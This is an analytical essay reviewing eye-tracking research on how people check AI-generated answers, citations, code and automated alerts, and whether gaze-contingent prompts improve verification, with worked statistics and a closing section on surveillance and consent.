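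CASRA, a Swiss research centre, announced in June 2025 that it had run an experiment on that question. It recorded screeners' eye movements, including how long they looked at the threats, with and without software that marks guns and knives. CASRA promised to share its findings after the analysis, but no results seem to have appeared yet. The most informative bags would be those in which the software marks the wrong object or nothing at all, especially if the researchers report whether screeners looked at the unmarked weapon before deciding.

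## How people read AI-generated answers and check their sources

A baggage screener can see the whole bag on one screen, but the evidence for a chatbot's answer is often on a linked page. Knowing that someone looked at a panel is also less informative when the panel contains text, because a person can look at a paragraph for ten seconds and read only its first line. Researchers therefore need measures that track gaze from word to word.

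Research on reading provides four eye-tracking measures. First-pass time is the total duration of fixations on a phrase from when the gaze first reaches it until the gaze leaves it. Re-reading time is any later time spent on the phrase. A regression is a movement of the gaze back to earlier text. Skipping is passing over a phrase without fixating on it.

Suppose an AI answer says "The trial of 4,000 patients found 12% fewer deaths", followed by a citation number. A reader fixates on "The trial" (200 ms), then on "of 4,000 patients" twice (250 and 200 ms) and "found 12% fewer deaths" once (300 ms). The reader then goes back to "of 4,000 patients" (220 ms), returns to "found 12% fewer deaths" (180 ms) and moves on to the next sentence.

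| Phrase | First-pass time | Re-reading time | Skipped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial | 200 ms | 0 | no |
| of 4,000 patients | 450 ms | 220 ms | no |
| found 12% fewer deaths | 300 ms | 180 ms | no |
| Citation number | – | 0 | yes |

The reader made one regression, from the result back to the number of patients. They may have wondered whether the trial was large enough, or lost track of what the text was saying.

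Re-reading an answer can expose a contradiction within it, but the reader has to find the 12% figure in the report of the trial to verify it. Researchers who want to measure verification should therefore apply the reading measures to the relevant passage in the source. Counting cross-checks works less well here, because opening a source takes some effort and even a careful reader may do it only once.

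These measures also require a very accurate eye tracker, because even a small error can record a look at a citation number as a look at the next word or line.

### Why a look at a citation is not a check

A citation number contains no evidence for or against the claim, so a look at it shows at most that the reader noticed that the answer cites a source. *Attribution Gradients* (2025), which presents a tool for examining citations, reports that AI answer engines often make statements that their cited sources do not support. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) rated 1,517 references from nine AI systems and had to adapt their scoring method to cover fabricated and inaccessible ones. If a score counts every look at a citation as a check, it will wrongly include any reader who was reassured by the number and so didn't check the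 source.

To check the claim, the reader has to open the source, find the right passage, understand it and compare it with the answer. An attempt can fail at any of these steps, which is why *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* separates attempted verification from successful verification. An eye tracker can follow the reader as far as the passage if it keeps recording after the reader leaves the answer. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 3,000-word source takes more than twelve minutes to read, so most people who open it will scan for a matching number or phrase and may miss a sentence elsewhere that qualifies it.

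People seldom click on the sources cited in AI search summaries. In March 2025, 18% of the Google searches that Pew Research Center studied produced an AI summary, and 88% of those summaries cited three or more sources. According to *Answer Bubbles* (2026), which cites Pew's study, users clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits. Many searches are too trivial to need a check, so this figure alone does not show that people are careless.

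Ouyang and Narechania gave 12 students a better reason to check sources by asking them to judge the accuracy of answers from all nine systems, without mentioning the references. Students moved the mouse over references and clicked on them most often with ChatGPT, at rates of about 22% and 12%. The researchers recorded only mouse activity, so they may have missed students who read the names of sources without hovering or clicking. Some students may also have known the answer already, since one question asked why leaves change colour in the fall.

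People report checking more often than the low click rates suggest. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily, and 67% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. The survey result and the click rates can both be accurate, because people act on only some of the answers they read and can check those with a new search instead of the links provided. People may also overstate how often they check.

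Pyae found no link between trust and double-checking (a correlation of 0.01), and the margin of error excluded a moderate negative correlation. Without five people who gave the same response to every question, however, the correlation was −0.12, with a margin of error that reached −0.28. People who trust more could therefore still be modestly less likely to check, and small gaze studies could easily miss an effect of that size.

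### An AI summary above the search results

Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, tracked the eye movements of 36 people doing ten search tasks each. The participants used copies of Google result pages with an AI summary above ten ordinary results. On average, they fixated the summary for 27.3 seconds and the results for 14.8 seconds, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words.

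People looked at the summary for 170 milliseconds per word and at the results for 34 milliseconds per word. Reading at 240 words a minute takes 250 milliseconds per word, so they looked long enough to read about two-thirds of the summary and about a seventh of the results.

The experiment cannot show whether people look at citations, because the researchers removed the source links from the summaries to avoid problems with the eye-tracking equipment. Removing the links probably also affected participants' opinions, since four of them gave the lack of sources, or a similar concern, as a reason to distrust the AI summaries.

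Eight participants mentioned the need to check AI summaries, and some said they had used the ordinary search results to confirm the summary. A gaze record cannot easily separate these checks from ordinary searching, since in both cases the person reads the summary and then moves down the page. People also had other reasons to read the results. When the task was to find a fact, they spent 32.9 seconds on the summary and 13.5 on the results. When it was to understand a topic, they spent 25.9 seconds on the summary and 18.5 on the results, and the difference was not significant.

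A clearer test would put a wrong number in the summary and the right one in a search result. Readers who noticed the conflict should re-read both numbers, while those who were only looking for more information would have little reason to return to the summary.

### Judging claims with the evidence on the screen

Sun and colleagues made checking much easier by showing the evidence and the AI's advice together. Their 54 participants each judged whether 12 factual claims were true or false. Four claims came with no advice, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice. The researchers wrote both correct and incorrect advice for each claim, matched in length and format, so differences in gaze are less likely to come from some claims being harder than others.

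People made significantly fewer fixations on the claim and its evidence with correct advice than with no advice. When the advice was incorrect, they made more fixations on this text than when it was correct, and they took longest to move on to the rating panel. They had apparently taken in enough of both the evidence and the advice to notice a conflict. Peters and colleagues found no such difference when people judged an AI's classifications, so the effect may depend on how easily people can see from the evidence that the AI is wrong.

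Total fixation counts do not show when the extra looks occurred, and Sun and colleagues did not separate first-pass time from re-reading time. If people read the evidence first and went back to it after seeing advice that contradicted it, the difference should appear in re-reading time. It should appear in first-pass time if they read the advice first and then studied the evidence more suspiciously.

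The answers themselves hardly changed:

| | No advice | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78% | 77% | 82% |
| Answers that agreed with the advice | – | 77% | 18% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Average mental load (1 to 7) | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The second row follows from the first because each question had only two possible answers. If people had answered just as they did without advice, they would have agreed with correct advice 78% of the time and incorrect advice 22% of the time. The actual figures are close to these, so the advice seems to have had little influence on people's answers, although it did make them more confident, even when it was wrong.

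In this experiment, fewer looks at the evidence did not come with worse decisions. This is not strong evidence that people can safely look less when they use AI in ordinary life, because the experiment encouraged checking in two ways. The evidence was already on the screen, and after every trial with advice the researchers asked whether the AI had been right. After the first such question, participants knew they would have to judge the advice as well as the claim. Chatbot users seldom have to answer that question. The question may have made participants more alert to errors in general, but it cannot easily explain why incorrect advice drew more looks than correct advice, since it followed both.

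### Can gaze predict whether the answer is right?

Sun and colleagues also trained models to predict from gaze and pupil size whether a person's decision was correct, and tested them on people whose data were not used in training. Most of the models were about 79% accurate. The researchers concluded that eye tracking provides robust information about whether a decision is correct.

The numbers do not support that conclusion. Across the three conditions, people answered about 79% of the questions correctly, so a rule that always predicted "correct" would also have been 79% accurate, which is the base-rate problem again. The match extends to the F1 score, which combines the share of "correct" predictions that were right with the share of correct decisions that the model identified. For the rule, these shares are 79% and 100%, so

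F1 = 2 × 0.79 × 1 / (0.79 + 1) = 0.88

Most of the models also scored 0.88. When the researchers used only the trials with incorrect advice, several models reached 82% or 83%, but people had answered 82% of those questions correctly.

The area under the curve, where guessing scores 0.5, is a better measure than accuracy. The best model based on eye tracking alone reached 0.62, and one of the models with 79% accuracy scored 0.49, no better than guessing. Models that used only questionnaire answers, on topics such as age, experience with AI and trust in technology, reached 0.64. Combining the two kinds of data raised the best result to 0.66. Gaze may therefore contain a little information about whether someone is right, but not enough to identify individual mistakes reliably.

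Eye tracking did somewhat better at predicting how people felt about the task, with areas under the curve of up to 0.69 for mental load and 0.70 for confidence. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* also links gaze to confidence. Thirty people made 1,800 choices between pairs of AI-generated images and rated their confidence. They switched between the images 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low, 0.34 when it was medium and 0.31 when it was high. Over an average choice of 11 seconds, low confidence added less than one switch compared with high confidence.

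The number of switches predicted whether confidence was high with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always predicting the more common answer. The choices were matters of taste, so the study cannot show whether people who switched more chose better. But it gives another reason not to treat a high cross-check rate as proof of careful verification, since someone who looks back and forth between an AI answer and its source may be comparing them thoroughly or unable to decide which to believe.

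### Labels on news articles

Labels might help if people check AI text only when they know it came from an AI. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, had people read short news articles that an AI had edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles without a label. One group then read eight articles with a one-line label, and another read eight with a label of roughly 60 words that described the AI's role and mentioned review by human editors.

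The 30 people with usable gaze data fixated on each page for an average of 58.7 seconds with the short label, 53.5 seconds with no label and 49.5 seconds with the long label. The difference between the short and long labels was statistically significant. Prajod and colleagues suggest that the short label made readers wonder about the AI's role without explaining it, so they searched the article for clues.

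That explanation is plausible, but the researchers measured gaze on the whole page without separating the label from the article. At the speed people read the unlabelled articles, the long label would take about 12 seconds. If people read all of it, they had only about 38 seconds left for the article, far less than they spent without a label. They may have skimmed the label, or the promise of human review may have made them read the article less closely. Each label was also seen by a different group of only about 15 people, so a few slow readers could account for part of the difference.

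The participants had no source to check, so longer reading does not count as verification. The researchers told everyone to read the label, but six of the 40 people recruited said they had missed it or not read it in at least one session, and the results exclude them. People reading news at home are probably more likely to overlook a label.

### Programmers checking AI-written code

Programmers can check code in ways that readers cannot check news. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four short files. Some segments were labelled as AI-generated, though people had written all of the code. Each segment had the label for some reviewers and not for others, so code quality cannot explain any difference between how people reviewed labelled and unlabelled segments.

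Reviewers fixated on the labelled code for longer. The increase was about 5 seconds for a six-line segment that normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds (60%) for a more complex 25-line segment. It was negligible for code that was quick to review. Yet 20 of the 32 reviewers said they had treated labelled and unlabelled code the same way.

Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of thorough reading. Because the average length of reviewers' saccades did not change, they conclude that reviewers took more time over labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. But saccade length is a poor measure of thoroughness. If one reviewer reads a function once and another reads it twice, both moving about one word at a time, their saccades have the same average length, although the second has done twice as much reading. Re-reading time and regressions would distinguish them.

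The researchers put faults in the code but did not score how many the reviewers found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 reviewers said they used the prompt. Some looked back and forth between the two to check whether the code matched the prompt. Part of the label's effect may therefore have come from having something to check the code against rather than from distrust of AI.

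In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people to find and repair errors in code from the GitHub Copilot of the time. The researchers told half of them that an AI had written the code. This group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% in the other group, where 11 of the 14 people did not realise that the code came from an AI.

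The gaze data do little to explain the difference. The informed group had a higher ratio of time on code to time on comments (0.233 against 0.179), but this gap was not significant at the usual threshold. As printed, these ratios mean that both groups looked at comments more than four times as long as at code. That is hard to believe, and the paper may have the ratio the wrong way round. If so, the informed group spent relatively more time on the comments, which contained the instructions to Copilot, and may have been comparing the code with those instructions.

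Programmers can also check code without reading all of it. Tang and colleagues' participants often ran the program to check its output. Khojah and colleagues gave their reviewers no tests, but they cite an earlier study in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written the code. If researchers scored checking by time spent on the code, those reviewers would appear to check less. But a test can expose an error that a reviewer has read several times without noticing, so researchers should record what programmers run as well as what they read.

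## Whether displays that react to gaze improve checking

Most of the studies described so far used gaze records to judge afterwards whether people had checked. A gaze-contingent interface, a display that changes in response to where the user looks, could instead prompt people to check before they act.

### From a missing look to a prompt

Suppose an aid recommends a dose of potassium, and the doctor should compare it with the patient's latest potassium level, shown elsewhere on the screen. The software first has to detect that the doctor has not looked at the level. It adds up the time the doctor spends looking at the area around the number and checks the total when the doctor tries to accept the dose, because the doctor may still look before then. Tracker error can make this check wrong by assigning a look to an adjacent row.

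The software then has to determine whether it matters that the doctor did not look at the level. It may not matter if the doctor read the level before the recommendation appeared, if a nurse has just read it aloud, or if the dose would be safe at any likely level. The software could account for an earlier look or a safe dose, but it cannot detect that a nurse read the level aloud.

If the look does matter, the software can highlight the number, disable the "accept" button for a few seconds or ask the doctor what the level is. A highlight interrupts least but is easy to ignore. A delay gives the doctor time to check, but the doctor may just wait. A question takes the most effort, but the answer shows whether the doctor knows the number.

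Even a fairly good detector produces mostly unnecessary prompts if people usually check. Suppose that people fail to check 10% of cases, and that the software detects 80% of these but also wrongly flags 20% of the cases they did check. In 100 cases:

| | Prompt | No prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 unchecked cases | 8 | 2 |
| 90 checked cases | 18 | 72 |

Only 8 of the 26 prompts (31%) are warranted. For at least half to be warranted, the software could flag no more than about 9% of the checked cases.

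Even when a prompt is warranted, the recommendation it asks the user to check is usually right. If the aid is wrong in 2% of cases, and equally often in the cases people check and those they don't, only about one prompt in 163 gets someone to check a wrong recommendation they would otherwise have accepted without checking. At five seconds each, 163 prompts interrupt users for more than 13 minutes in total, and the user may still misjudge the one wrong recommendation. People who learn that most prompts are unnecessary will probably start dismissing them.

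### Alerts for people with several things to watch

Ratwani and Trafton built a live version of their model, which predicts when people will forget the last step of a task, and tested it on 30 students. When the predicted risk of forgetting reached 75%, a large red arrow pointed to the button the student had to press. Students without the arrow forgot the step 9.4% of the time, compared with 1.7% for students with it. The arrow did not significantly affect how well they did the sums that interrupted the task.

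The percentages imply that the arrow appeared about 25 times on 180 occasions. If this group would otherwise have forgotten as often as the other group, roughly 15 of those arrows were needed, a much higher proportion than 8 in 26. But the arrow showed students what to do, and pressing the button completed the task, whereas a prompt to look at a potassium level only starts a check. The experiment also had no group that saw the arrow every time, so it does not establish that the eye tracker was necessary.

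*Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* (Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, 2013) compared a gaze-based alert with a simpler one. Students supervised five simulated drones and had to steer them around hazards that kept changing position. Every half second, a model estimated the risk that a drone would fly into a hazard without the student reacting. The estimate was based on the time left before the collision, how long the student had taken to look at the objects involved, and how many fixations had gone to irrelevant objects. If the risk was high, the hazard flashed.

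In the first experiment, drones were damaged an average of 1.86 times when the correct hazard flashed and 3.95 times when a random one did. Students looked at 61% of the accurate alerts and 25% of the random ones, so they apparently learned to ignore useless alerts. In the second experiment, the simpler alert flashed as soon as a drone's path crossed a hazard, regardless of where the student was looking. Average damage was 2.70 with the simpler alert and 3.77 with the gaze-based one, but the difference was not significant.

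The two alerts led to different mistakes. With the simple alert, which came about 41 seconds before a possible collision, students more often looked at the problem, turned to something else and failed to return in time. The gaze-based alert was delayed to give students time to react, and came about 27 seconds before a possible collision. Students tended to miss the problem altogether more often with this alert, although the difference was only marginally significant.

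*EyeFrame* (2015) reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 42 people directed rescue robots on four to ten maps at once. The software drew a red frame around the map the person had gone longest without looking at, and a paler frame around the next most neglected map. With seven or more maps, people with these frames rescued far more victims than people with no frames or with frames around random maps. They also spread their attention more evenly, while the others favoured the maps in the middle of the screen.

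Gaze may have been more useful here because the frames did not depend on information about where the victims were. In the drone task, the software could calculate which drone was in danger, so it had little need for gaze data. Software that monitors a doctor's checking is more like the rescue game, since it lacks information about whether the aid's advice is wrong. But new victims kept appearing on the maps, so a neglected map became increasingly worth checking, while a potassium result stays the same. The experiment also did not test frames that moved from map to map in a fixed order, which might have helped as much.

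### Warnings that follow the driver's gaze

*Gaze-contingent interfaces* (Addi, 2022), from Delft University of Technology, tested 16 Mercedes-Benz employees in a mock car cabin that simulated partly automated driving. The participants did memory tasks on the central screen and had to touch the steering wheel when a warning appeared. The warning appeared either always on the instrument display behind the wheel or on whichever of the two displays the driver was looking at.

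Drivers took an average of 1.60 seconds to look at the fixed warning and 0.33 seconds to look at the one that followed their gaze. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which gave a time of zero to drivers who were already looking where the warning appeared. The averages also leave out warnings that drivers responded to before looking at them (30% of the fixed warnings and 18% of the gaze-following ones).

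Drivers did worse on one memory task with the faster, gaze-contingent warning. In that task, they had to judge whether each letter matched the one before. They scored 81.9% with the fixed warning, which Addi reports as 11.7% higher than with the gaze-contingent one. Scores on a second task, which combined sums with remembering letters, hardly differed between the two warnings.

Because the memory tasks kept drivers' eyes on the central screen, the gaze-contingent warning always appeared there. A warning fixed to that screen would have appeared in the same place without an eye tracker. The thesis also measured how quickly drivers noticed a message, not whether they checked the road, and a driver can touch the wheel while still looking at the central screen.

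Addi describes an earlier simulator experiment by Pomarjanschi and colleagues that comes closer to verification. When distracted drivers were not looking at a dangerous event, a brief cue drew their gaze to it. They noticed the events 23% sooner and had fewer collisions. In a simulator, the location of the danger is already known, but a real car would have to detect it first.

### Showing searchers where they have looked

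When a person checks an X-ray or a bag scan, the software may be able to identify only the parts they have not looked at. Showing people those parts seems promising, since radiologists never look at about a third of the lung nodules they miss. Two research groups tested the idea independently, and both expected it to work.

*Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017) reports six experiments in which 109 people searched photographs or artificial textures for a small, faint shape. In three experiments, people could hold down a key to see a red overlay on the areas they had already searched or on those they had not. Neither overlay made them faster or more accurate, and even frequent users did not benefit.

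In the fourth experiment, a grey mask covered each part of the image until the person looked at it. People took much longer but were no more accurate.

In the last two experiments, people gave an answer, then saw which 10 of the 24 areas they had looked at the least and could change their answer. In the first of these, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate rose from 0.66 to 0.79. The improvement disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent targets. They consider the earlier gain a false positive, partly because the highlighted areas contained the target in only about 8% of the images that had one. Without feedback, people missed 29% of the targets, so most misses were probably in areas they had already looked at.

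Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, had students look for Waldo, a cartoon character hidden in crowded scenes, or for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the images contained the target. The table shows the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate:

| Feedback | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Waldo: grey cover lifts where the person looks | 50.1% | 63.9% |
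| Waldo: areas turn grey after the person looks | 56.7% | 43.4% |
| Waldo: grey cover lifts automatically, area by area | 49.1% | 32.1% |
| Letters: grey cover lifts where the person looks | 32.4% | 30.5% |
| Letters: areas turn grey after the person looks | 32.4% | 29.0% |

All three differences for Waldo were significant, but two were for the worse. When areas turned grey after a look, people returned to them less and gave up sooner, after 19 seconds instead of 30 when Waldo was absent. Each area contained many figures, so one look was often not enough. A verification display that ticks off each source after a glance could also discourage a second look.

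Peltier and Becker also describe how Wolfe and colleagues tried to slow people down with "speeding tickets" for answering too quickly. People took longer to answer but were no more accurate, perhaps because they had already decided and were just waiting. Disabling an "accept" button for a few seconds could easily have the same result.

These experiments are weaker evidence against prompts that point to a single source. A searcher who learns they haven't searched a corner of the image still has to find and recognise a faint target there, while a doctor who sees a highlighted potassium level only has to read it and compare it with the dose.

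### An assistant that watches people read

Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaze to Guidance*, built an assistant that used gaze to infer what readers found difficult. Readers wore glasses that filmed the page and tracked their eyes. Every half second, the system sent a language model an image with a dot marking where the reader was looking. The model listed what the reader had looked at and searched the list for signs of difficulty, such as long pauses and re-reading. After the passage, a voice assistant offered help. Each of the 36 participants also used a version that inferred the difficulties from the text alone.

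Participants rated the gaze-based account of their difficulties as more accurate, at 5.5 out of 7 compared with 4.3. They were rating how well the system had described their reading, not whether its explanations were correct.

Recall of facts rose from 88.9% without gaze to 96.3% with it. With three questions per passage, that is eight more correct answers out of 108 across the whole group. Scores on questions about deeper understanding were 51.9% with gaze and 49.1% without it. Neither this difference nor the one on questions about definitions was significant. The experiment did not measure error detection, so it is unknown whether such an assistant would help people notice a false statement in an AI answer.

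Some participants said the assistant mistook re-reading for confusion when they were confirming something or connecting ideas. One was comparing two terms, but the assistant responded as if they needed both defined. A prompting system that made this mistake would interrupt people because they were checking. In pilot sessions, the assistant interrupted people while they were reading, which frustrated them even when it had correctly identified a difficulty, so the researchers moved the help to the end of the passage.

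### Looking only to satisfy the system

If a display requires a look before it accepts a decision, people may learn to glance at the right place without taking anything in. Even looking in earnest doesn't guarantee that they will respond correctly. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes, after which the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 crashed while looking at the object. The researchers attribute this to drivers not understanding that they needed to act. These drivers would have met a gaze requirement without trying to cheat it.

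To find out whether people who are required to look at a source check it or only glance at it, researchers could plant an error in the aid's advice that the source contradicts. Suppose 100 people work without the requirement, 60 of them look at the source, and 48 reject the wrong advice. Another 100 work with the requirement, and all of them look. If nobody rejects the advice without looking, and the extra 40 people check as well as the others, about 80 should reject it. If only 50 do, the requirement has led 40 more people to look but only two more to reject the advice.

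People would need to work with the requirement for days or weeks before meeting the planted error, to have time to develop shortcuts. The drone and rescue-robot experiments gave participants only about 20 minutes with the alerts. Each person should also meet only one error, because people become more careful after seeing an aid fail. With 35 people in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in rejections from 48% to 80%.

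The researchers could then ask participants what the source had said and remove the requirement. People who had formed a habit of checking should remember the contradictory figure and keep looking at the source. Those who had only learned to meet the requirement would probably stop looking, and would have forgotten the figure or never read it.

Asking people for the figure during ordinary work would also make the requirement harder to evade, since a glance is not enough to answer. But most of the benefit would then come from the question, and the eye tracker would only be used to time it. Asking at random times, without an eye tracker, might work nearly as well and would be a useful comparison.

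### Surveillance and consent

If an employer used the software's log to judge how careful people are, many entries would be misleading. In the example, 18 of the 26 prompts would count against someone who had checked. The software only needs to detect whether the user has looked at the required source, so it could delete the gaze data after each decision.

Danry and colleagues recommend telling users what the system records and infers, keeping as little raw data as possible and letting users control when tracking is on. Their participants were volunteers, but an employee whose manager installs an eye tracker may find it hard to refuse. The employee's consent means little unless refusing has no consequences at work.
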